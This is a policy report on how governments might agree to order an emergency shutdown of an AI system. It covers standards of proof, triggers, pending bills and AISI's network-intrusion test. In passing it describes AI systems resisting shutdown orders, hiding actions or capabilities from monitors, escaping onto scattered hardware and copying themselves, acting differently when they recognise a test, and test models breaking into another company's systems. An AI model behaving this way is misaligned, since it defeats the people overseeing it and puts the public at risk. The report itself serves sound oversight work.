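# How governments could agree that an AI system must be shut down in an emergency

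## What the governments would have to agree on

An emergency shutdown of an AI system is a government-ordered stop, at short notice, to training, running or serving it. Training is the long computation that produces a model. Running the model (inference) means using it to answer questions or do tasks, and serving it means offering it to customers. Refineries and chemical plants have used similar stops for decades, with automatic systems that halt a process when conditions turn hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the AI version in the same terms, as a way to quickly interrupt whatever is feeding a harmful event. A refinery is in one country and under one government, but the developer, machines and users of a leading AI system are often in different countries. A stop that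 holds everywhere may therefore need several governments to act together, and each will want evidence first.

### The range of possible orders

The mildest order takes a public model off the market. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two models made by the American developer Anthropic, which withdrew both for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality (Perez 2026, *The Law of Stop*). A government could also halt a training run or order a data center to power down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis 2025) treats control over training and control over inference as separate capacities, because a ban on training does not stop a dangerous system that already exists. For a system that has spread onto personal computers, its last resorts include cutting parts of the electrical grid and using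 electromagnetic pulse weapons to disable electronics over a wide area, though the three researchers are unsure that even these would work.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill still before Congress, includes a graduated list of responses, some milder than a shutdown: slow the system down, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, shut it down, or move the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

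A suspension is a temporary shutdown that governments can reverse if the alarm proves false. Permanent closure might mean deleting a model or ending a project. The practical difference is largely whether the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are kept. Under the House bill, a developer that receives a shutdown order must preserve them, along with its operating records, so that the system can be restored. Lifting a suspension also takes evidence. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that relaxing containment before anyone has removed the threat restores the conditions that existed before containment.

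### Why one government may not suffice

A single government can stop what lies within its own borders. That may be enough if a developer keeps all its machines there, but often it will not be. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a model treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, concludes that no such agreement could work without both the United States and China. Copies of one model may run in data centers in several countries, where customers build businesses on it, and the engineers who understand it may be citizens of several more. If the weights have leaked, ordering the developer to shut the model down will not stop the stolen copies. Gruetzemacher writes that containing a system that has established itself across borders requires either coordination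 or violating other nations' sovereignty.

### What counts as an emergency

Two kinds of danger could prompt a shutdown order: people could misuse a capable AI system, for instance to attack computer networks or develop a weapon, or they could lose control of it. Governments are familiar with misuse from other technologies, but loss of control is a newer danger, and published accounts differ on where it begins.

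The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the most widely backed definition of loss of control, which is that nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree about how likely this is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires only that there be "no clear path to regaining control", whether people ceded control passively or the systems actively undermined it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, focuses instead on cases where oversight fails to constrain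 an autonomous system, with potentially catastrophic results. China's AI Safety Governance Framework also acknowledges the threat of an AI that evades its creators and gathers resources to copy itself, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, compared the published definitions and found no consensus, even on whether lost control is by definition hard to recover. They worry that loose usage will lead officials to cry wolf. Their alternative is a scale with three degrees:

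- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

The House bill instead ties the power to order a shutdown to a "covered incident", which can be any of four things: interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down; unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage; the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or the pursuit of a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended.

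The differences matter when someone has to classify an event. Suppose a system in commercial use hides one action from its monitoring software, and engineers notice and switch the system off within the hour. Under the House bill this is a covered incident, and an official could issue an order even though nobody was hurt. On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, it is at most a deviation. It is not loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, because regaining control took little effort. Two governments could share every log file from that hour and still disagree about whether there had been an emergency. An AI policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date". In its loosest usage, the term would cover a chatbot that gets around one of its own safeguards.

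The bill also excludes events in structured testing, so it is unclear whether it would cover cases like those of July 2026, when models being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's systems.

### Four findings

Whatever definition they use, governments that order a shutdown together are committing themselves to four separate findings:

1. The system can cause, or has caused, grave harm.
2. The governments have identified the right system.
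3. The developer cannot or will not contain it in time.
4. A shutdown would help more than it harms.

The first can rest on an event or on a forecast, which require quite different evidence. Investigators can reconstruct an event, but a forecast depends on tests of what the system can do, and ability is only one of the three conditions in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The House bill uses both. It would have officials consider rules with graduated measures that apply when there is "evidence of a credible risk", but an emergency order requires a determination that an incident "has occurred".

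To identify the system, officials need to know the model, which copies are involved, where they run and who is directing them. Barnett and colleagues think tracking down a system that has escaped onto scattered hardware could be very difficult or effectively impossible.

The developer is usually the best source on whether an AI system can be contained, but it has an interest in the answer. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures. Showing that a developer cannot repair a system also requires a technical judgment about the repair, while showing that it will not requires a judgment about the company's intentions.

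Finally, the governments would have to agree on how likely the shutdown is to work and how that compares with the damage it would do. Neither is obvious. Cutting grid power might not stop the system, for example. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Feldgoise and colleagues add that broader interventions may do more collateral damage, and recommend that officials look for the least disruptive measure that would halt the incident.

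An invented case shows how governments can agree on three findings and still disagree on the fourth. A developer in the country of Arden serves a model from data centers there and in neighboring Belmar. Over one weekend, copies of the model working as automated agents break into the control software of three seaports and stop all cargo for a day. After reading the logs, inspectors from both countries agree that the harm is grave, that this model caused it, and that the developer needs two weeks for a repair, during which the agents could attack again. Arden wants to suspend the model everywhere. Belmar refuses because its hospitals use the model to schedule surgery and order medicines. Nobody has tested the older software that would replace it, and Belmar's ministers expect patients to die if the model is suspended for two weeks. Belmar offers to block only the agent functions, but Arden's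 engineers think the agents would get around the block.

More proof about the seaports will not end this dispute, because Belmar already accepts it. A successful trial of the hospitals' backup software might.

### Burden, standard and threshold

The burden of proof, the duty to produce evidence, falls on whoever loses if nobody produces any. Arden carries it if the model keeps running by default, and the developer carries it if the model stays off until someone shows that it is safe. The burden can also shift during the process. Under the House bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security must first determine that an incident has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. After the order is issued, the developer has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days,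 the request fails.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a claim counts as established. A government's action threshold is the probability of serious danger at which it prefers shutdown to waiting. Suppose that Arden and Belmar both put the chance of a second attack at 20 percent. By most standards of proof, neither has established that an attack is coming. But Arden, which has little to lose from a suspension, might act at 5 percent, while Belmar, whose hospitals would be affected, might act only at 40. They would then disagree about the shutdown order despite agreeing on the evidence and the odds. Even if a common standard of proof settled what the two governments believe, it would not by itself settle whether they order a shutdown.

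An emergency stop can be used too late or needlessly, and Perez illustrates both mistakes with the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026, at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, riders walked past a man caught at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. Pressing the button needlessly can also injure riders. In Somerville, the hazard was in plain view and anyone present had the authority to act. Few people can recognize the hazard with an AI system, so Perez asks what evidence should justify a stop and whose knowledge should count.

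### From signal to decision

Between the first sign of trouble and a joint order lie roughly six stages, though a real case may repeat some of them or take them out of turn:

1. *Signal.* A developer's monitoring software, an outside tester or a victim notices something.
2. *Verification.* Other people check that it is real, by repeating the test or examining the records.
3. *Attribution.* Investigators establish which system caused the event, who developed it and who was directing it.
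4. *Sharing.* The government that holds the evidence, some of it perhaps secret, chooses what to pass on.
5. *Joint assessment.* Safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models, produce or endorse one technical finding together.
6. *Decision.* Each government weighs that finding against its own action threshold, and they issue an order or do not.

Most published work on AI emergencies covers only part of this path. Gruetzemacher borrows the sequence of detection, verification, response and recovery from computer security incident handling, but sets aside detection and verification to focus on response. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

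The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades early signals on a scale of warning levels that runs up to 5. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers a consistent pattern across several deployments. At level 4, incidents are widespread, with signs of strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control mechanisms have failed and few options for containment remain. Because the evidence gets stronger as the chance to act on it shrinks, governments that insist on level 5 proof would get it only when a shutdown could help least.

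Governments could save time by agreeing beforehand on triggers, which are observable facts that start a review or a suspension. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments define such triggers before a crisis and give their safety institutes formal powers to respond. Reporting also needs attention, because the House bill would allow a developer fifteen days to report an incident, longer than many emergencies would last.

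### Where agreement stands

As of early December 2026, no group of states has a common standard for deciding on an emergency shutdown, and national law provides little basis for one. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

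The United States and Britain, close allies, have not settled the question even at home. On July 23, Congressman Ted Lieu announced a House bill that would require a kill switch (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). In late November, he was still trying to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

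Governments have so far issued statements of shared concern. The digital ministers of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, discussed the security of advanced AI on October 20, and the chair's statement left a high-level expert group as one option (Akinai, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*). The signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published on November 10, accept that no state, company or international organization can manage all these risks alone. The United States and China are further from agreement. The September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had earlier announced plans for an incident line on AI risk (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

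## How much proof to require, and from whom

How much proof a government should require before an emergency shutdown depends on both the harm the AI system might do if it keeps running and the harm of switching it off. Evidence that justifies suspending a model for two weeks may be far too weak to justify shutting it down permanently.

### One government's action threshold

Let p be the probability that serious harm follows if the system keeps running, and L the loss if it does. A shutdown may not prevent all of that loss, because copies may survive elsewhere or some damage may have happened already, so let e be the share that it would prevent. If the shutdown costs C, a government that wants to keep expected losses as low as possible should order it when

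p × e × L > C

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the action threshold:

p > C / (e × L)

Suppose, for illustration, that L is $2 trillion and e is one half. A shutdown then saves $1 trillion if the danger is real. A suspension that costs $20 billion is worth ordering if the probability of danger is above 2 percent, while a permanent closure that costs $500 billion is worth ordering only if it is above 50 percent. If C is larger than e × L, a shutdown is not worth ordering even if the danger is certain.

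A 2 percent threshold means acting on dangers that are very probably not real. Suppose a government orders fifty suspensions at $20 billion each, and only one of the fifty systems would have caused a disaster. Few ministers would want to defend 49 false alarms, but the policy would break even, because the suspensions would cost $1 trillion in total and preventing the disaster would save the same amount.

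The value of e depends partly on what other governments do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the model treaty of November 2025, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If acting alone prevents only a tenth of the loss, the threshold for the $20 billion suspension rises from 2 to 10 percent, though it falls again as other governments join.

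The threshold also depends on how much harm the order would prevent. A two-week suspension only postpones the harm if nobody uses the time to fix anything, whereas a closure might prevent most of it. If the closure in the example prevented nine-tenths of the loss instead of half, its threshold would fall from 50 percent to about 28 percent.

### What the formula leaves out

Estimates of L differ enormously. The probability threshold for the same suspension is 8 percent if L is $500 billion and 0.2 percent if L is $20 trillion. Nobody has a credible dollar figure for human extinction, and any very large figure pushes the threshold close to zero.

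The model treaty accepts that conclusion. It considers even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and points out that nuclear regulators, among others, impose strict measures against risks hundreds of times less likely. It also cites a 2023 survey of people recruited through leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

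Such estimates are hard to use in an emergency. They concern the whole future of AI, while an official needs the probability for one system over the next few weeks, which could be thousands of times smaller. And if the loss L can be as large as anyone likes, a rumor is enough to justify closing any laboratory. A government could guard against this by requiring specific evidence about the system before it multiplies the probability by L. That is prudent only if a dangerous system would produce such evidence in time for the government to act.

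The shutdown can also do harm. Belmar, the invented country whose hospitals depend on the suspect model, would count patients' deaths in C, and money is a poor unit for comparing them with deaths from an attack. Even when the harm is measured in money, the risk of breaking something essential can be the largest part of the expected cost. If the $20 billion suspension also carries a 5 percent chance of a $400 billion failure in hospitals or power supply, its expected cost doubles, and so does the threshold. *Bureau of AI's Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article on a trade site for risk managers, calls a shutdown order a "paper control" if nobody has mapped its effects on dependent systems. Officials cannot estimate C without that map.

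The formula also leaves out the option of waiting to learn more, which a government often has. Suppose that p is 3 percent, just above the threshold, and that a two-day test would show for certain whether the danger is real. Shutting down today leaves an expected loss of $50 billion, made up of $20 billion for the shutdown itself and $30 billion for the harm it fails to prevent. Testing first, and shutting down only if the test confirms the danger, costs less if a shutdown two days later would still prevent at least about 18 percent of the loss. If the harm would be complete within hours, waiting is a mistake. Real tests are also less reliable than this one, so waiting for them is worth less.

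### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities advance quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

That dilemma concerns policy in general, where waiting may mean another year of research. In an emergency, officials may have only days, but they do not need to settle every disagreement about the evidence. Suppose that competent experts put the probability of danger between 0.5 and 10 percent. They all agree that permanent closure is unjustified, because it requires 50 percent on the figures above. They disagree about the suspension because their estimates fall on both sides of its 2 percent threshold. More evidence is worth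 gathering when it could move an estimate across the threshold.

If that evidence is unavailable, whether the system keeps running depends on who carries the burden of proof. For a new and opaque technology, who carries that burden may therefore matter more than the exact standard of proof.

### Making governments prove danger

A company can usually keep operating until the state shows a reason to stop it, and the House kill-switch bill follows this pattern. Putting the burden of proof on the state protects developers from officials who act on a hunch or a grudge. It also requires the first government to seek a shutdown to make a case that other governments can examine before joining it.

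The developer holds most of the evidence. On September 16, 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined a coalition in telling Senate leaders that lawmakers have no "meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models can do. The coalition also accused AI companies of not being fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. It wants Congress to require independent audits and to have the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards.

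Reporting duties partly correct the imbalance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the deadlines in several jurisdictions. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the European code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

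A report contains only what the developer noticed and thought worth reporting, so a government that bears the burden of proof also needs people who can investigate for themselves. Bureau of AI points out that an external review is not independent if the laboratory selects what the reviewer sees.

### Making the developer prove safety

The alternative is to require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain has required them from offshore oil and gas operators since the early 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator writes the argument and the regulator looks for flaws in it.

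A safety case for an AI agent might begin with the claim that selling access to it will not lead to a serious computer break-in. The developer could argue that the model lacks the skill, and show the results of tests in which experts removed its safeguards and tried to get it to attack a practice network. Or it could concede that the model has the skill but argue that the safeguards would hold, and provide records from a team hired to try to defeat them. The first argument assumes that the testers drew out everything the model can do. The second assumes that nobody has stolen the weights, and it fails if they leak, even though the model itself has not changed.

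No developer could write a convincing safety case over the weekend of an emergency, but one already on file could save time because it lists the assumptions on which safety depends. Governments could agree to suspend a model when one of these assumptions fails, until the developer shows that the system is still safe without it. Governments would then need to prove only something narrow, such as a theft of the model's weights.

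Some laws already put the burden of proof on developers. Zhang and colleagues describe China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, which require companies to register their models and pass a security assessment before releasing public services that could influence opinion or mobilize people. Most of what companies must show concerns content, such as respect for "core socialist values" and the avoidance of discrimination, rather than the kind of harm that would call for an emergency shutdown.

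A proposed California ballot initiative would have gone further. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, a commission would have reviewed companies' plans for guarding against dangers, including loss of human control, and issued, modified or revoked their certifications each year. Developers would thus have carried the burden of proof in ordinary times. The commission could also have issued emergency orders when it saw "imminent catastrophic harm".

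A regulator that demands near-certain proof of safety might never be satisfied. The drafters of the model treaty argue that the inner workings of current AI are effectively opaque, and that nobody can be certain how a model would act in situations unlike its training. If so, a developer cannot prove that a highly capable model would never do harm, and requiring near-certainty would amount to a ban. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses a very strict standard under which researchers would extract the algorithms inside a neural network and prove mathematically that they satisfy safety requirements. Supporters of a moratorium might welcome such a standard, while governments that want the benefits of AI would probably settle for evidence that the remaining risk is low.

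A lenient regulator may accept a weak safety case, because the company writes the case and profits if it succeeds. Outside review can expose gaps. For example, the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's own risk report inadequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. But someone still has to decide whether the remaining gaps justify a shutdown.

### Letting a countable trigger decide

Governments can avoid some of these arguments by agreeing on a trigger in advance. In a crisis, they then need to show only that a model, a training run or an event has met the agreed condition, without also having to prove that this is dangerous.

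The simplest thresholds are based on the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. The model treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. Inspectors could check compliance because advanced training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which are easier to find and monitor than dangerous ideas.

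The drafters admit that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities. They set the limit low because they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. They cite estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train its R1 model and that OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 to train gpt-oss-120B. The limit would have forbidden training either model, although anyone can now download both. Training above the limit breaks the rule, but that alone is weak evidence that the resulting model is dangerous.

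Compute limits also suit some emergencies better than others. They can stop a training run before a new capability appears, but a model that finished training last year could start hacking into seaports' computer systems without exceeding any compute limit.

Capability thresholds are more directly tied to the danger. They are central to what Zhang and colleagues call frontier safety policies, in which developers commit in advance to particular safeguards if tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a Chinese framework of this kind in July 2025. It has "yellow lines", which call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can trigger restrictions on further development or release. A model crosses one of the red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread.

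Zhang and colleagues see Chinese and Western policies converging, and the dangers that these policies name do overlap considerably:

| Policy | Legal force | Dangers named | Who sets the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework | Voluntary | Cyberattack, biological threats, loss of control | The framework itself |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack; cyberattack; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Each developer |
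| California Senate Bill 53 | Law | Help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, evasion of the developer's control | Each developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | Catastrophic misuse, loss of control | Each developer |

There is some agreement on severity too. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as an event that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, a threshold they consider consistent with both Senate Bill 53 and the top tier of China's natural disaster plan.

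But a shared list of dangers doesn't settle how dangerous a system must be before governments shut it down. Under the three Western policies, developers choose their own thresholds, so two companies could set different ones for cyberattacks. The Chinese framework is a voluntary model for industry, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that China's binding rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. American and Chinese officials could agree that help with biological weapons is intolerable and still have no common test score at which they would act.

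Evaluation-based pausing would supply that score. Governments or companies agree on a set of tests and a limit for each. If a model exceeds a limit, its developer stops training or serving it, adds safeguards and tests it again before resuming. In a joint version, developers of comparable models also pause, so that none gains an advantage by continuing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, already produces ratings that could trigger a pause under such a rule. In November 2025 it reported on fifteen code-writing models and rated two as high risk, partly because of how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code from them.

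### The November 2026 proposals

California and members of Congress proposed new shutdown powers within two days of each other in November 2026. On November 18, the Governor of California published *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which set out recommendations that state officials had drawn up with four outside experts. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies. Companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and prepare verified protocols for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency", and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

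The announcement does not define an emergency. In CalMatters' account, *Lost Coast Outpost's Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the power would cover systems that state officials "deem dangerous", so officials would decide what evidence to consider and how much proof to require. The plan is more specific about reporting. According to *Newsweek's Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report most safety incidents, and still have 24 hours to report "imminent catastrophic risks". Newsweek adds that the shutdown mechanism would have several layers of intervention instead of a single switch.

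On November 19, three members of the U.S. House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would create emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Celeste Maloy, the Republican among the three, wants developers to show that "they've done their homework" before wide use, which would place a burden of proof on them. For an emergency order, the government would presumably have to show the danger.

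These phrases describe how bad the harm must be and how soon it must threaten, but not how probable it must be. "Danger" could mean a 2 percent chance or a 60 percent chance, and officials would issue very different orders depending on which they chose. Requiring "immediate" danger could also exclude serious cases. Suppose that AI agents break out of a test, attack another company, and stop when the developer ends the test that evening. When officials receive a report two days later, the danger is serious but arguably no longer immediate. The next test might go the same way, but officials would have to base their case on that prediction. California's broader word, "emergency", might let them act, but developers would have less idea what to expect.

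When Congressman Ted Lieu introduced the kill-switch bill in July, he described a power to stop a system "that can cause catastrophic harm", a test based on the system's capability. The bill's text instead requires that an incident has already occurred.

Bureau of AI objects that the phrases in the California and SAFE AI Act proposals are "standards of judgment, not measurements", so whoever holds the shutdown power would have to decide under pressure what evidence is enough. The article relies on summaries of the two proposals, and final legislation could be more precise. Some vagueness may also be deliberate, since legislators cannot list every way an AI system might become dangerous. Two of the triggers in the House kill-switch bill, ten deaths and $100 million in damage, are precise and easy to count, but they are met only after the harm has occurred.

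Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would mainly give officials more evidence. Introduced in July, it would require model documentation, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to *Ripon Advance's Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). According to Bureau of AI, an updated version would guarantee embedded access for independent verifiers and extend reporting to deception by models. A government with such access could meet a given standard of proof sooner, even if Congress never defined an emergency.

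None of these proposals is law. On December 7, California lawmakers introduced a package that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, as reported in *KTVU's California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

### False alarms, poor proxies and aging thresholds

Critics of a low standard of proof worry most about false alarms. The break-even calculation above assumed that the fiftieth suspension costs the same as the first, which is doubtful. After several needless stops, customers may move to suppliers abroad, developers may cooperate less, and other governments may ignore the next warning. C would rise and e would fall, so the threshold would climb with every false alarm. Governments could reduce these effects by keeping each stop narrow, for example by blocking only a model's ability to act as an agent. They could also publish the evidence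 afterward, so that others can judge whether a false alarm was reasonable.

One objection to countable triggers is that they measure the wrong thing. Finke writes that when states set conditions for relaxing a limit on AI training, the conditions that best track the real level of risk tend to be the hardest for rival states to check. The same is true of conditions for stopping. Anyone can compare a FLOP count with a limit. Whether a model can help a novice build a biological weapon is closer to what governments fear, but it is much harder to establish. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to try to meet a condition whatever its purpose, while others may try to keep restrictions in place after they stop being useful. For example, a developer might train a model to score just below a limit, and a competitor might lobby for a limit that only its rival exceeds.

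Defenders of triggers can reply that a poor proxy is good enough for a step that does little harm if taken by mistake. If crossing a compute line leads only to an inspection, a false alarm wastes some staff time and causes some embarrassment. The same line would be a reckless basis for deleting a model. Governments could also require both a high test score and some sign of trouble in use before suspending a system, though each added condition makes it more likely that a dangerous system will stay in use.

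A fixed limit on training computation also becomes more permissive over time, because better algorithms and data make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable each year. The model treaty's drafters expect this, and Finke concludes that a cap on computation would not by itself pause AI progress. Capability thresholds stay useful longer, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is equally dangerous however little computation was used to train it. The tests for these capabilities still need replacing as models and testing methods change.

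One remedy is to revise the thresholds regularly, which the treaty would allow after it takes effect. The treaty would give these decisions to a small council, initially just the United States and China, partly because a small group can adapt faster. But every revision would require new negotiations, and either country could block a lower limit that would hurt its own companies. Under an automatic schedule, the limit would fall each year unless the council voted to keep it, so whoever wanted to keep it would have to persuade the council. The limit could also fall too fast if progress in algorithms slowed.

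### A low standard for a short suspension

One compromise, based on the formula, is for governments to order a short suspension on weaker evidence and require stronger evidence to extend it, since a longer suspension costs more. In the earlier example, a two-week suspension cost $20 billion and required a probability of 2 percent. With L and e unchanged, a three-month renewal costing another $120 billion would require 12 percent. Permanent closure would still require 50 percent.

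American courts already work in a similar way. They tolerate a low standard for a temporary restraining order because it soon expires. A federal judge can issue one before hearing from the other side, but it lasts at most fourteen days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. A longer injunction requires notice to the other side.

For AI, governments could start the two-week suspension when a countable trigger is met, then jointly judge the danger to decide whether to renew it. During the suspension, the developer would hand over logs and give testers access to the model, so that governments get the evidence they lacked when they ordered the suspension. Testers can run the model on isolated machines, so it need not be available to customers.

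Finke finds that a fixed time limit ending with a vote on extension is easy to verify and well supported by precedent. But if developers expect the limit to lapse, they can spend the time preparing to expand, and lobbyists can organize around the date. Finke has long agreements in mind, though a suspended company might also stall for two weeks in the hope that the governments still have too little evidence. The governments could remove most of the advantage of stalling by pausing the time limit whenever the company withholds records.

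Finke recommends pausing development for a fixed period. A new organization would be set up at the start and, at the end, would specify the conditions for resuming development safely. In an emergency, governments could appoint the investigators on the first day and have them announce what they intend to test. Otherwise the governments may spend the suspension arguing about what would count as an answer.

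Who carries the burden of proof at renewal remains a political choice. If the suspension lapses by default, governments must find better evidence within two weeks or let the system return. If it continues by default, a temporary stop can become permanent without anyone proving that the system is dangerous. The default matters most when the feared behavior would appear only in rare circumstances, because two weeks of testing may barely change the estimated probability of danger.

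## What technical evidence can show about an AI system

During a two-week suspension, investigators could collect five main kinds of evidence: tests of what a model can do, tests of what it tends to do unprompted, records of real incidents, the developer's logs, and disclosures by the developer's staff. No single kind supports all four findings needed for a joint shutdown order, which are that the harm is grave, that investigators have identified the right system, that the developer cannot or will not contain it, and that a shutdown would do more good than harm.

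| Evidence | What it helps to establish | Who can obtain it | How fast | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Grave harm, as a forecast | The developer, and testers it admits | Days, if the test already exists | Real targets differ from simulated ones, and testers may not draw out everything a model can do |
| Tendency test | Grave harm, as a forecast | The developer, and testers it admits | Days to weeks | The model may act differently when it recognizes a test |
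| Incident record | Grave harm, as an event; the right system | Victims, police, network operators, the developer | Hours for a first report, weeks for a full account | The circumstances may have been unusual, and many incidents go unnoticed |
| Developer's logs | The right system; whether containment works | The developer, and anyone it shares them with | Hours to months | Searches miss things, and the developer chooses what to share |
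| Staff disclosure | Whether the developer can and will contain the system | Any official or journalist an employee trusts | At once, but checking takes longer | One person sees only part of the company and may have a grievance |

Technical evidence is least useful for judging whether a shutdown would do more good than harm. Usage logs show which hospitals and banks rely on a model, but only those customers know how well they could manage without it.

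### The December 2026 network test

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers ask it to try. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on December 1, 2026, which describes how three OpenAI models tried to break into a simulated company network without human help.

The network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier tests, but it left none in this one, so a model had to discover its own way in.

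| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. If the runs were independent, twelve successes in twelve attempts give 95 percent confidence that the model would succeed on this network at least 78 percent of the time. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its test networks before.

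The improvement was rapid. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the network would take a person 20 hours.

AISI concluded that the new results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of the company's own scale. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The Zero Energy result is mainly relevant to the second criterion.

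Several conditions limit what the test implies about real attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main ones:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking.
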